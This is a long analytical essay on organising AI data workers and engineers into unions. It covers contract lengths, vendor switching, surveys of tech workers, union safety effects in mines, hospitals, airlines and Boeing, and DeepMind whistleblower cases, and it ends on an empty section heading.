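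Short contracts make it easy to get rid of a union organiser, because the employer can let the contract lapse instead of dismissing them. Fifteen of the 63 workers who gave the length of their contract had less than three months, and 14 of those 15 worked for Sama. Sama also accounted for 18 of the 20 people whose contracts had been renewed three times or more. About seven in ten of those who named an employer had worked there, so these figures partly reflect the make-up of the sample. Still, Sama kept many people for a long time on contracts that it could let lapse every few weeks.

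Suppose a vendor has 300 moderators on three-month contracts, so a union needs 151 members for the majority that Kenyan law requires. If the vendor replaces a fifth of the staff each quarter, a union with 150 members loses about 30 and has to recruit 31 newcomers to reach its majority, when newcomers are most anxious to have their contracts renewed. It would lose more if the vendor targeted members for replacement.

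### Moving the work, and working alone

A union that overcomes these obstacles can still lose what it has won when the client changes vendors. The client ends the contract or lets it expire, and the vendor, with no work left for the people on it, makes them redundant for economic reasons. That explanation is true but incomplete, because the client then buys the same work from a second vendor. The second vendor has no obligations to the first one's staff or their union, and may prefer to hire people who have never been in a dispute. If the workers sue, the vendor blames the client, and the client replies that it never employed them.

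Clients ended their contracts with the workers' employers in Nairobi in 2023 and, with some differences, in Barcelona in 2025, as Google had with the employer of American raters a year after they won a raise. A client need not be hostile to unions to do this. It may have good reasons to change suppliers, which makes retaliation hard to prove. The work can also leave the country. Of the 17 data-work firms that Pidoux and colleagues mapped in Africa, 11 also run centres on other continents, so a client might be able to move its moderation elsewhere without changing suppliers. The union's members drew up the map, partly from what they knew as employees, and a data scientist put it together. It could help a union trace where its members' work has gone.

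Isolation affects moderators and annotators differently. Only 3 of 67 respondents worked entirely from home, while 37 worked only in an office. Pidoux and colleagues stress that offices make surveillance easier, but offices also put 200 people with the same complaint in one place, and Nairobi's union grew out of that. An annotator who logs in to a platform at home may never learn the name of another annotator. At the first meeting of Data Workers United, one person asked how to organise where no community exists yet. An experienced colleague from Venezuela replied that the most important thing was to break out of isolation by talking to others and collecting information. A Kenyan advised looking for people going through the same thing.

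### Did engineers turn them away?

No record of these organisations describes engineers refusing to admit data workers, but most of these places had no engineers' union that could have refused them. When Nairobi's moderators voted to form a union in 2023, no union had a formal agreement with Meta covering its British engineers, and its American engineers had no union contract either. The unions that DeepMind's engineers and Google's American engineers joined are both open to data workers, and some data workers have joined them.

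Moderators and engineers have organised separately mostly because they have different employers in different countries. A Kenyan moderator could not have got a contract through a union of engineers in California, even if its rules had allowed moderators to join. The best evidence for this is the works council at TikTok in Berlin, where moderators and other staff had the same employer in the same country and were represented by the same body.

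But Nairobi's moderators also chose to found their own union, although an established one was willing to help them. Richard Mathenge, a former team leader at Sama, wanted it to become an umbrella body for moderators and tech workers across Africa, according to the biography published with his contribution to *Data Workers Organizing*. That would have been closer to an industrial union than anything engineers have proposed. Participants at the 2025 Berlin meeting discussed a union specifically for data workers. Kinyua writes that members should define for themselves what representation means, in an industry that usually overlooks them. Annotators could do that in a union where they were the majority, even if it included engineers, but they might not be able to in a mixed union led by engineers.

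Data workers want some of the same things craft unions wanted. Every member of the moderators' steering committee has a university degree, and in their paper they argue that employers and the public should recognise data work as a skilled occupation. The Berlin meeting considered vocational certificates, which chambers of commerce might award. The AFL's craftsmen similarly used apprenticeships to show that their work took skill, but they could also stop employers from hiring anyone who had not served one. Data workers have no such power, so a certificate would help its holder find a job but would do little to raise pay while vendors can hire people without one.

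### How far the IWW is a precedent

The membership of the 2023 moderators' union looks a lot like that of the IWW's branch at Lawrence. Both grew fast and took in people of many nationalities whom employers had thought too divided or too easily replaced to organise. However, the IWW set out to enrol both skilled and unskilled workers, while the Kenyan organisations have so far attracted only data workers.

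Turnover weakened the Lawrence and Nairobi unions in different ways. Lawrence's members went back to the mills after they won, and nine in ten had left the union within about eighteen months. In Nairobi, most of the leaders had lost their jobs before they started the union. Former employees can sue, publish and speak freely because they have less to fear, but they cannot strike or count towards a majority at a vendor where they no longer work. That may be why the Kenyan moderators have got further in the courts than anywhere else.

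The IWW also refused on principle to sign fixed-term contracts, whereas moderators in Kenya want one but have found no employer willing to sign. German employers have a legal duty to deal with works councils, which is closer to the position the Wagner Act gave the CIO. The Essen moderators' modest gains look more durable than the raises at Lawrence, but they will last only as long as Telus has work in Essen.

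The comparison with the IWW is weakest on repression. The IWW's leaders went to prison, while Oyange and his colleagues describe lost jobs, a suspected blacklist, and a ministry that did not answer their letters, all of which are much milder. Kenyan courts have also ruled for the moderators several times against one of the world's largest companies. A union can survive a hostile ministry for years if its members still have jobs at the vendor. The 1917 raids removed the IWW's leaders but left the mines and lumber camps where its members worked, whereas Meta's decisions of 2023 and 2026 removed the moderators' workplace.

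## Surveys and interviews with tech workers and data workers

DeepMind's staff left data workers out of their demands, but that is weak evidence of whether they would share a union with raters. Researchers and pollsters have questioned both tech workers and data workers, but mostly about pay, layoffs and unions in general, and seldom about each other.

### How many belong to unions, and how many say they would join

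Most American engineers have no union that could exclude annotators or content moderators. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026) counts 239,000 union members among 6.5 million employees in computer and mathematical occupations. That is 3.7%, the same as in 2024 and down from 3.8% in 2023. About 46,000 more were covered by a union contract but were not members. Among office and administrative staff, 8.7% were union members.

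These numbers are a poor measure of AI workers because AI engineers are a small part of the 6.5 million and the table has no line for annotators. The Bureau also leaves out the self-employed, which probably excludes many raters who work as independent contractors.

According to the same release, full-time computer workers who belonged to unions earned a median of $1,665 a week in 2025, compared with $2,045 for non-members, although union members earn more in the workforce as a whole. The Bureau doesn't adjust these figures for employer or region. The most likely explanation is that many of the union members work for governments, where a third of all employees belong to unions and tech salaries are lower. Still, a Google engineer who looked up these figures would not find an obvious financial reason to join a union.

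Far more tech workers say they would join a union than have joined one. In August 2024, Blind, an anonymous forum for employees with verified work emails, polled 1,901 American tech professionals, and 67% were favourable to joining. Voronoi, a data graphics site, describes them as willing to join if their company offered a union, while LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, describes them as likely to join. Slashdot's *67% of American Tech Workers Interested In Joining a Union* gives 94% at the software company Intuit and less than half at Apple, Tesla and Google. The poll covered 34 companies, with an average of about 56 respondents each, and even a random sample of 56 can be wrong by 13 percentage points either way.

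Blind's users are not a random sample either. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The morale of tech workers is plunging as layoffs mount* (2026) reports that before the large layoffs began in 2022, Meta and Microsoft employees posted there about career success four times as often as about job insecurity. Since then, they have posted about insecurity more often than about success. People who visit the site because they fear for their jobs probably like unions more than their colleagues do.

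Even so, interest has very likely grown. Dice's *Union Fever at Tech’s Biggest Firms is Weak* (2019) reports that when Blind asked a similar question in 2019, Amazon had the highest share of staff who thought they needed a union, at 39.1%. The two polls don't measure quite the same thing, since someone can think a union unnecessary and still join one, but wording is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

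No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked AI engineers specifically. In a 2026 AFL-CIO poll of Americans in general, nearly two in five respondents trusted unions to protect them from AI, and 6% trusted their employers (Gizmodo's *It Seems Like a Great Time for Meta and Amazon Devs*). In July 2026, 4,500 Google employees signed an Alphabet Workers Union petition for protection against layoffs (KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026)). That is fewer than one in twenty of the company's employees.

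### Workers or professionals

Engineers who want a union may want one for engineers only. Electrical engineers who voted in 1944 to bargain apart from technicians gave professional pride as one of their reasons. According to a 2020 essay in the magazine Logic, Google's staff had traditionally seen themselves as professionals, creatives or entrepreneurs, partly because of their salaries. But the organisers of the 2018 walkout at Google, a protest over sexual harassment, included contractors in their demands and wrote that "we have to take action together".

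*Trouble in paradise* (Niebler, Thaa and colleagues, 2025) traces the popular use of "tech worker" to union drives by highly paid software staff. Organisers now apply the term to everyone from engineers to warehouse staff, hoping that a shared name will make them act together. Not all of these workers adopt it. In one recent set of interviews, a logistics worker welcomed support from the office staff but did not identify as a tech worker.

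Niebler and colleagues summarise a study of German carmakers, where mechanical engineers and software specialists increasingly work together. Each group has adopted some of the other's methods, but they still think of themselves as separate professions. If two groups of similar standing who work together feel this way, AI engineers and raters who have never met are unlikely to feel like one occupation.

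Niebler's *Within and Against*, a study of Berlin based on interviews and fieldwork, notes that IT professionals have long had a reputation as a "labor aristocracy". A delegate from Portland used almost the same phrase when warning the AFL in 1919. Niebler finds that Berlin's tech workers have become more political in recent years, although their class position remains contradictory. Such research mostly covers ordinary tech staff, whose views may differ from those of researchers with stock worth millions. Dorschel, for instance, interviewed data scientists and designers in Germany and the United States for *The Social Codes of Tech Workers*.

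Many annotators hope to become engineers. *Whose AI Dream* (2022) draws on interviews with 25 annotators in India, ten managers and twelve AI engineers who used annotated data. It reports that the annotators were often engineering graduates who expected the job to lead to work on things like self-driving cars, but they had few routes upwards and their companies kept raising their targets. Annotators in this position might well want to join an engineers' union, and a certificate that marked them as a separate occupation might appeal to them less than it did to the data workers who met in Berlin.

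Some engineers take an interest in annotators' conditions. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on AI companies, describes teams that have changed how they pay annotators, offered mental health support or opened channels between annotators and engineers. The teams do this partly to get better data, since practitioners increasingly think that a more varied group of annotators makes a dataset fairer. As customers, the companies can reverse these decisions.

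### What organisers say about contractors

*The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed interviews about working together across the divide. The researchers spoke for about 90 minutes each with 44 people who had organised tech workers at 28 workplaces in the United States. They recruited people on social media, at an organisers' conference, through an activist network called the Tech Workers Coalition, and through referrals from other participants. Most participants were full-time employees of tech companies, three worked for subcontractors of large tech companies, and two organised at platform companies.

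All 44 interviewees had already decided that organising was worth the risk, so their views are a poor guide to the typical engineer's. Three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns, and the team held back results that employers might use against unions. Organisers may therefore disagree more than the published account suggests. The interviews are still useful for showing where attempts to include contractors run into difficulty, because people who favour such attempts have little reason to exaggerate the problems.

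One difficulty is resentment. A data analyst on contract to a large company described earning "literally a third of what the person sitting across from you is making" for the same work on the same project. The job then became labelling data for a system meant to automate it, and hundreds of labellers in India working on the same data lost their jobs. Yet the analyst thought that white-collar and blue-collar workers had more in common than they realised.

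Some engineers and other full-time staff organised to support colleagues employed on worse terms, but the organisers disagreed about how to do it. A former union official found it hard to build "wall-to-wall" unions, which take in everyone at a workplace. When people's conditions differ so much, the official asked, "what does solidarity actually mean or look like?" Another organiser wanted union halls, apprenticeships and job placement run by workers. This is close to the AFL's old system, but the organiser proposed it as protection against layoffs and did not mention excluding anyone.

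Two others admired the Hollywood strikes by the Writers Guild and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, because members with very different incomes had struck together. But the Writers Guild is a craft union, and its strike shows only that such a union can unite rich and poor members of one occupation. An AI union would need to unite rich and poor workers in different occupations, most of them with different employers.

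Organisers also disagreed about bargaining. Some thought strikes were the only way to get results. A union official defended unions such as the Alphabet Workers Union, which can teach people at large companies to organise even where it cannot negotiate for them. Lower-paid workers usually put pay and job security first, and many of the others wanted more say in company decisions.

That last difference is smaller than it looks. A platform data worker who spoke to Sum and colleagues was horrified that their own labelling might have helped to build weapons used in Gaza. "I don't want to bargain," the worker said, and called for data workers to use their power as the people who made the systems. DeepMind's engineers object to military uses of their work for similar reasons. They can ask their employer for a right to refuse, whereas a platform worker may learn what a task was for only after finishing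 it, if at all.

The organisers of one union campaign did not involve colleagues abroad because American law kept them out of the bargaining unit. Management then portrayed the union as hostile to foreign workers, which helped to defeat it. One organiser called leaving them out a "huge error". A union of AI engineers that ignored raters overseas would let its employer make the same accusation. But if the union included them, agreeing on pay would not be easy. An organiser on a platform with workers in many countries pointed out that its base rate was too low to live on in the United States but could support several generations of a family elsewhere.

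### What data workers report

The AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey of 160 American data workers, which ran from April to July 2025, is the best source on what raters would bring to a joint union. The organisers tested the questions on union members before posting the survey on social media. Respondents most often worked for Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI or Welocalize. The percentages are rough because the sample is small and the union wants these workers as members. The survey report also gives the share of independent contractors as 23% in one place and 19% in another.

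Pay depended heavily on the type of contract. Part-time employees, nearly half the sample, earned a median of $14.60 an hour. Full-time employees earned $21 and independent contractors $20.50, but most contractors were not paid for training. Half of respondents had been with their employer for a year or less.

When asked about risks to society, 74% of the data workers surveyed were concerned that AI would spread disinformation, 54% about surveillance and 47% about the suppression of free speech. About half thought they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% thought it would replace their own. Many people outside data work would say the same, so these opinions are weak evidence that data workers have special knowledge of AI's dangers.

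The workers' reports about their own tasks are much stronger evidence because they are first-hand. More than half of those with a target time for each task thought it was often too short to do the work accurately. A Telus worker described having five paid minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. Some 87% said they had received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Raters for Google's Gemini had previously skipped answers that needed expertise they didn't have, but in late 2024 Google changed its instructions to encourage them to rate whatever parts they understood.

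Engineers see only the finished ratings, so they have a practical reason to want raters in their union, but the survey cannot show whether any engineers agree.

Respondents wanted paid time to recover from disturbing content (63%) and better health insurance (51%), and only 23% had insurance through their employer. Engineers at a company like Google already have good insurance, so a joint union would have to use some of its bargaining power on things engineers don't need. The published results don't show whether raters would want engineers in their union. A December 2025 survey in Kenya for *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) also focused on working conditions, and the researchers found their respondents through a data workers' collective.

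### A survey that would test exclusion

None of these researchers published findings on whether engineers would let raters into their union. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) came fairly close. It studied how people who commission work on task platforms see the workers, but its questions were about the workers' identity, motives and methods.

A survey could show each engineer one of two imaginary union ballots, chosen at random. One would propose a bargaining unit of engineers only, and the other a unit that also included raters. If support were lower for the second, the difference would measure the wish to exclude raters. This would work better than asking engineers outright, because few people will tell a researcher that they want to keep out colleagues who earn $15 an hour. Membership would need a separate question, since an engineer might welcome raters as fellow members and still want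 a separate contract.

Other versions could help explain why support fell. Raters might make up 10% of the unit in one version and 70% in another, to test whether engineers mainly fear being outvoted, as they did in 1944. Another version might give engineers a separate vote on the terms that apply to them, like the one the United Auto Workers gave its toolmakers. Asking engineers to accept a smaller raise, such as 4% instead of 5%, so that raters could have more would test the bargaining models, which predict that most senior engineers would refuse.

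To reliably detect a fall in support from 50% to 40%, such a survey would need about 400 answers to each of its two versions. The total of about 800 would be at least two-thirds of the workers in DeepMind's proposed unit, so the survey would have to cover several companies.

Raters should get a matching ballot, since some of them may prefer a union of their own, as Nairobi's moderators did. Researchers can reach raters without a union's help. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes how the researcher Ter Hoeven collected more than 5,000 replies in Europe by posting a short survey as a task on the platforms where data workers look for work. This method would miss people in vendors' offices, who would have to be reached another way.

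Even then, an engineer who answers "yes" on a survey has not paid dues alongside raters or lost a day's wages for them. The Alphabet Workers Union's own records are a better measure. If the union published how many of its members are engineers and how long they stay, outsiders could see how many keep paying dues to a union that has so far done more for contractors than for engineers.

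## Measured effects of unions on safety in mines, hospitals and airlines

A union can make its members safer, make the public safer, or protect people who report problems, and it can succeed at one while failing at the others. AI companies face all three issues. Moderators in Nairobi developed post-traumatic stress from the posts they reviewed. A patient who believed a model's claim about ginkgo might have gone without proper treatment. Sama's annotators lost their jobs weeks after some of them told journalists what Meta's glasses were recording.

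Unions of AI workers are too new and too small for anyone to have measured their effect on safety. Other industries have kept better records for much longer, particularly of deaths and injuries.

### Coal mines

The United Mine Workers, the industrial union that the AFL exempted from its craft rules in 1901, has campaigned for safety since its founding. By the 1980s, a committee of miners at each mine inspected the mine itself and also accompanied government inspectors. The union's contract with the main employers' association let the committee shut down a dangerous section in extreme cases.

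Yet most studies of the 1970s and 1980s found that union mines reported as many injuries as other mines, or more. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, re-examined the question using records of 2,645 underground American mines from 1993 to 2010. The share of active mines with a union fell from 18% to 9% over that period.

Injury records at union and nonunion mines are hard to compare because they depend on someone reporting each injury. A nonunion miner may keep quiet about a bad back for fear of losing the job, while some unions may encourage doubtful claims. Either would make union mines look more dangerous than they are. Morantz therefore sorted injuries by how easily they could go unrecorded. A mine can hardly hide a death or what Morantz calls a traumatic injury, such as an amputation, fracture or burn. The remaining injuries include strains that build up over months, for which a doctor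 often has only the miner's word about the cause.

Morantz then estimated how many injuries of each kind a mine would have for its hours of work, given its size, age, productivity, location, past injuries and past safety penalties. The table shows how union mines differed from non-union mines that were alike in these respects.

| Kind of injury | How easily it goes unrecorded | Difference at union mines |
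|---|---|---|
| Nontraumatic | Most easily | 35% more |
| All injuries | Fairly easily | 15% more |
| Traumatic, including deaths | With difficulty | 24% fewer |
| Deaths | Hardly ever | 65% fewer |

Unionization was associated with fewer deaths and traumatic injuries but 15% more injuries overall, as one would expect if union mines were safer and their miners also reported more injuries. The estimate for deaths is rough because there were only 353 in the whole period, 75 of them at union mines, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 83%. The increase in all injuries mostly disappeared when Morantz added confidential data on geology and mining methods for the later years, but the reductions in deaths and traumatic injuries remained.

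Union mines might still have been safer for reasons other than the union. Their miners were somewhat older, and Morantz had no figures on age or experience at each mine. Government inspectors also spent more time at union mines. Morantz doubts that inspections explain the result, because the extra inspection time was greatest at small mines and the safety gain was greatest at large ones. Another bias probably makes the measured gain too small, since miners at dangerous mines have more reason to unionise.

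A stricter test compares each mine with itself before and after it gained or lost a union. Among the 164 mines whose union status changed, the reduction in traumatic injuries shrank to about 10%, which could be chance, while the reduction in deaths stayed above 60%. Morantz puts little weight on this test because more than half of those mines had a major disruption, such as a new owner or a long closure, at about the same time. That objection is reasonable, but without this test the result for traumatic injuries depends on comparisons between different mines.

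The union's benefit in reducing traumatic injuries was also clear only in the larger half of mines, and only from about 1999, thirty years after Congress passed the main mine safety law. Morantz's preferred explanation is that the union needed that long to train enough members to use their rights. A union official said it "can take a generation to institutionalize a robust safety culture". Data workers would find it difficult to build such a culture because so many of them are new to their employer.

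The evidence from mines is most relevant to moderators, because they too need protection from harm to themselves. Psychological injury resembles Morantz's nontraumatic category, because a diagnosis depends largely on what the patient reports. If moderators at one vendor won a union contract, recorded cases of psychological injury there might well rise at first because more of them would be reported. A client comparing vendors could then mistake the vendor with the most accurate records for the most dangerous one.

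### Hospitals

Nurses' unions offer a better test of whether a union protects people outside it. Ash and Seago (2004), in *The Effect of Registered Nurses' Unions on Heart-Attack Mortality*, found that heart-attack patients were 5.5% less likely to die in hospitals with unionised nurses, after allowing for differences in patients and hospitals. Their working paper, *Do Unionized Registered Nurses Reduce AMI Mortality?*, reports an average death rate of 14.6% for these patients in California's acute care hospitals, so the difference is about eight deaths per thousand patients. The result held up when they allowed for unobserved differences between hospitals, but they compared different hospitals rather than following the same ones as their nurses unionised.

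*Nurse Unions and Patient Outcomes* (Dube, Kaplan and Thompson, 2014) follows Californian hospitals over time and compares patient outcomes after the 39 elections that nurses' unions won with outcomes after the 11 they lost. It uses this comparison because hospitals where nurses sought a union were already getting worse relative to others, and a comparison with all hospitals would have wrongly attributed that earlier decline to the unions.

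The researchers used 13 measures that an earlier medical study had linked to nursing, including pneumonia and pressure sores that patients developed in hospital. They chose the list in advance, so they could not pick only those that improved. After a union win, 12 of the 13 improved relative to hospitals where the union had lost. The clearest declines were in disorders such as delirium and depression, which fell by more than half, and in metabolic emergencies such as diabetic crises, which fell by about 17%.

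Most of the other improvements were too small to be statistically significant individually, and the average improvement across all 13 was modest. Deaths in hospital fell by about half a death per thousand patients, from a base of 23, but the margin of error included zero and a small increase. The unions probably improved care, but this study does not confirm that they saved lives.

The largest improvement came in the year of the vote, and most of the rest followed within a year. First contracts often take longer than that to negotiate (the game testers at Raven waited three years), so new staffing rules are unlikely to explain all of the improvement. Better morale might have contributed, as might a greater willingness among nurses to speak up. Management might also have improved care in response to the campaign, but the hospitals where unions lost had campaigns too. There were only 11 of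 those hospitals, so an unrelated change at two or three of them could have affected the comparison.

Nurses' strikes can also harm patients. Dube and colleagues cite a study by Jonathan Gruber and Samuel Kleiner, who found that deaths in hospital rose by more than 18% during nurses' strikes. A union of AI engineers would have a similar problem if the people who watch for dangerous misuse stopped work while the model stayed online. It could exempt them, but it would lose some bargaining power.

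Improvements in one kind of care may not carry over to another. Dube and colleagues also describe a national study of nursing homes by Aaron Sojourner and others, who found that unions had no effect on the quality of care. The two results can both be right, because the work in nursing homes is different and Sojourner's team used a different method and different measures of quality.

In 47 of the 50 Californian elections, the bargaining unit contained only registered nurses. One occupation bargaining alone can therefore help people outside the union. However, the election records do not show whether the same unions admitted orderlies or cleaners elsewhere, so the measured effect is that of a nurses-only unit and not necessarily of a craft union.

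### How an airline safety report travels

American airlines offer the most detailed example of protection for people who report mistakes. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program, an airline and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), agree not to punish employees for most errors they report. If the employees have a union, it normally joins the agreement. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) sets out the rules.

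Suppose a pilot realises after landing that the crew flew at the wrong altitude. The pilot sends a report to the programme's manager, who logs it, removes the pilot's name if the parties prefer, and passes it to a review committee with one member each from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA. Since 2018 the law has presumed that such reports qualify for the programme, but the committee can still reject one that involves crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsehood, recklessness or an intentional violation.

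The committee decides by consensus, so each member must find a decision acceptable, though not necessarily the best one. If the members cannot agree about a possible violation of the rules, the FAA's member decides. Once the committee accepts the report, the FAA takes no action against the pilot. The airline may not use the report to discipline the pilot, but it may still act on evidence it obtained some other way. The committee can ask the pilot to do extra training, and a pilot who refuses loses the protection.

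The committee has less power over the airline. If a badly written checklist caused the pilot's mistake, the committee can recommend a new one, but the airline may decline. The programme's manager then has to record the reason. The union's member on the committee can therefore do much more to help the person who reports a hazard than to get the hazard fixed. The ethics body that DeepMind's staff want could have the same weakness if its role were only advisory.

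This arrangement works partly because the FAA can punish pilots. They need an FAA certificate to fly, so they have a good reason to report in exchange for leniency. AI engineers and raters have no such certificate to lose. They fear punishment by their employer or its client instead, so a similar programme at an AI company would depend mainly on the company's promise not to use reports against them.

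The programmes cover each occupation separately. The scheme began as a test for pilots at a single airline, according to FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*. The trade publication AIN (2007) reported that the scheme "hasn't flown with maintenance techs". FAA's *Active ASAP Participants* (2023) has separate entries for pilots, maintenance staff, dispatchers and flight attendants. Madison Square Garden, which has its own flight operation, has an entry for each of the four. Protection began with pilots, a highly paid craft, and slowly reached other workers without their having to share a union.

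Separate programmes can still leave some workers unprotected. A pilot's report may reveal a mistake by a mechanic whom no programme covers. The review committee can invite the mechanic to file a report and gain the same protection, but it does not have to. If the committee invites the mechanic and gets no response, the FAA's member refers the matter for investigation. An engineers-only programme at an AI company could create the same problem. An engineer might be protected from punishment after reporting that careless ratings had damaged a model, while the raters were blamed even though their managers had told them to ask Gemini.

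A contractor's employees have protection only if the airline's contract with that firm requires both them and the firm to follow the programme's terms. This rule excludes many workers by default, but Google could include raters simply by writing such a clause into its vendor contracts. The clause would cover raters in any union or none.

Any party can leave a programme at any time for any reason. Defense Daily's *Air Safety Program on the Skids* reported that American Airlines, Delta, Comair and US Airways had all dropped their programmes for pilots. Delta's pilots evidently got theirs back, since the pilots' union ALPA (2025) reports that one of their captains sat on a review committee in October 2025. Defense Daily also gives the scheme some credit for lower accident rates, but those rates depend on many other things, including better aircraft. The FAA makes a narrower and more convincing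 claim, that it could not otherwise obtain much of the information in the reports.

### Boeing

Boeing's engineers and technicians belong to SPEEA, and its assembly workers to the Machinists. After two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, Congress ordered an independent review of safety at the company. The review panel published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. It conducted more than 250 interviews and examined seven surveys by Boeing and the two unions. The unions' surveys gave the panel evidence that did not come from management, and helped to show that many employees did not know about the company's safety efforts.

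More than 1,000 Boeing workers approve designs and carry out inspections on the FAA's behalf. They are supposed to act independently of the company that pays them, like staff at an AI company who judge whether a model is safe to release. Boeing had reorganised this group to reduce interference, and the panel thought the change had helped. But managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. The panel also learned that managers who set pay and promotions might be asked to investigate safety reports. Many interviewees doubted that the reporting system would protect them.

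Some Boeing employees told a panel of FAA-appointed experts that they did not get an expected raise after reporting a safety concern. ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* reports these accounts and Boeing's response that it strictly prohibits retaliation. Contractors in the group felt that managers scrutinised their work more or less closely depending on whether their reports were positive.

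Workers who are denied a raise will find it very hard to prove that it was a punishment, and a contract that only forbids unfair dismissal does not help them if they keep their jobs. Fixing pay by grade in the contract leaves managers less room to retaliate. AI engineers get much of their pay in stock, so their union would probably need rules on how managers award it as well as a ban on unfair dismissal.

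Boeing, the Machinists and the FAA had a reporting agreement in Washington state like those at airlines. Not all other sites had one. The review panel found the same gaps for SPEEA's members and non-union staff, and recommended such programmes at every site. The FAA announced in *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it had accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

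Seven weeks before the panel reported, a door plug, which covers an unused door opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Value the Markets' *NTSB meets on door plug investigation of terrifying Alaska Airlines flight* explains that Spirit AeroSystems, then an outside supplier, had made and installed the plug. Boeing's workers in Renton, Washington, opened it in September 2023 so that others could repair damaged rivets. They did not record the work, so nobody inspected the plug after they closed it, and four bolts were missing. Federal investigators blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight (NTSB, *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, 2025). They also faulted the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix its known problems with such records.

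Workers told investigators they were under pressure to work fast and to do jobs they were not qualified for. Only one of the 24 people on the door team had ever removed such a panel, and that person was on holiday, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing led to Alaska Airlines door*.

The accident began in a unionised factory, in the one state where the panel had found a reporting agreement with the Machinists. A single accident cannot show how many others the union or the agreement prevented. But protecting people who report problems helps only if they notice the problems, and whoever closed the door panel may not have known that anything was wrong. Likewise, raters without adequate training will not warn anyone about a dangerous answer they cannot recognise.

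### Craft or industrial?

None of these studies compares craft unions with industrial unions in the same industry. Morantz compares mines with and without a union, and the hospital researchers compare hospitals with and without a nurses' union. The miners' union was linked to a larger gain, but this doesn't show that industrial unions improve safety more, because the researchers measured different things and the miners were protecting themselves from accidents, while the nurses were protecting patients from poor care.

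The studies give some reason to expect either kind of union to improve safety, with stronger evidence for its members' safety than for the public's. They give no reason to think that an industrial union of engineers and raters would prevent more harm than two separate unions. A safety argument for the industrial union has to rest on how the work is done, for example that raters see false medical advice and engineers can change the model. That is a sensible argument, but two separate unions could also agree to share reports, as long as the company did not forbid it.

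Hospitals would be the best place to test the difference, because they record patient outcomes and nurses' bargaining units vary in which other staff they include. Three of the 50 units that Dube and colleagues studied combined nurses with other skilled staff, such as pharmacists and laboratory technicians. Leaving these three out made little difference to the results, but three are far too few to compare with the other 47. A national study might find enough mixed units, though it would have to account for the possibility that nurses choose to share a unit mainly at hospitals where staff already work well together, since those hospitals might be safer anyway.

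## Case reports: AI workers who raised safety concerns

AI companies have nothing like the airlines' review committees, so a worker who sees a danger has to tell a manager, a regulator or a journalist. Engineers and data workers have both done this. The engineers mostly kept their reputations and sometimes won changes to their contracts. Data workers more often lost their work, and a few got it back because a union took up their case.

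### Sofia Liguori and the lifetime ban on criticism

Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity through the grid more efficiently. She had no part in Google's military contracts. Breese (2026) interviewed her for *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* and reports that she knew nothing at first about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel. She learned more about it on maternity leave. When she returned in August 2025, she wrote to her team urging them to act.

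A senior manager refused to let the team discuss Nimbus at a meeting. Liguori then posted news articles in internal channels, and she says the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against aggressive language. Google has said its work for Israel is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads.

In late April 2026 Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Liguori and more than 600 colleagues had petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, against it. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work the next day, using sick leave and holiday. While still an employee, she told Bloomberg that managers had asked staff to trust them but that "it's all left very broad" (quoted in *Incredibly Ashamed*, International Business Times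 UK). She resigned on 20 October and made the terms of her employment contract public.

The contract had a non-disparagement clause that barred Liguori from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind for the rest of her life. Unlike a non-disclosure agreement, which keeps a company's information secret, a non-disparagement clause can forbid someone to criticise the company even on the basis of what newspapers have already reported. Most of what Liguori objected to had already been in the newspapers. She told Steinhorn that, from her own research, no other leading AI company had such a restrictive clause.

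Colleagues checked their contracts and found the same wording. By early November, a Google executive had told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left, and Google had dropped it for new hires. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that staff also wanted the clause removed from existing contracts. One employee, quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, said, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." By 1 December, Google was considering amending those contracts.

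Google gave way about two weeks after Liguori resigned, without a lawsuit or a union contract. She had supported the union drive, and the prospect of a ballot may have made managers more careful, but the bad publicity and the fear of losing more researchers probably mattered most. The promise protects only people who have already left. Researchers who criticise Google while still employed there have to worry about losing their jobs as well as about the clause.

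Google kept both contracts, so Liguori did not get what she had originally asked for. Alex Turner, another DeepMind researcher, went through senior managers and had no more success. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, a July 2026 essay, Turner describes sending the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a proposal for limits on government use of its AI. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who did not act on it before Google signed the Pentagon deal. Turner then left. This is one side's account, but it suggests that a researcher could get a proposal to the chief executive, whereas a rater in Texas who wrote to Hassabis would be writing to the head of a company that does not employ them.

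### Timnit Gebru and the OpenAI exit agreements

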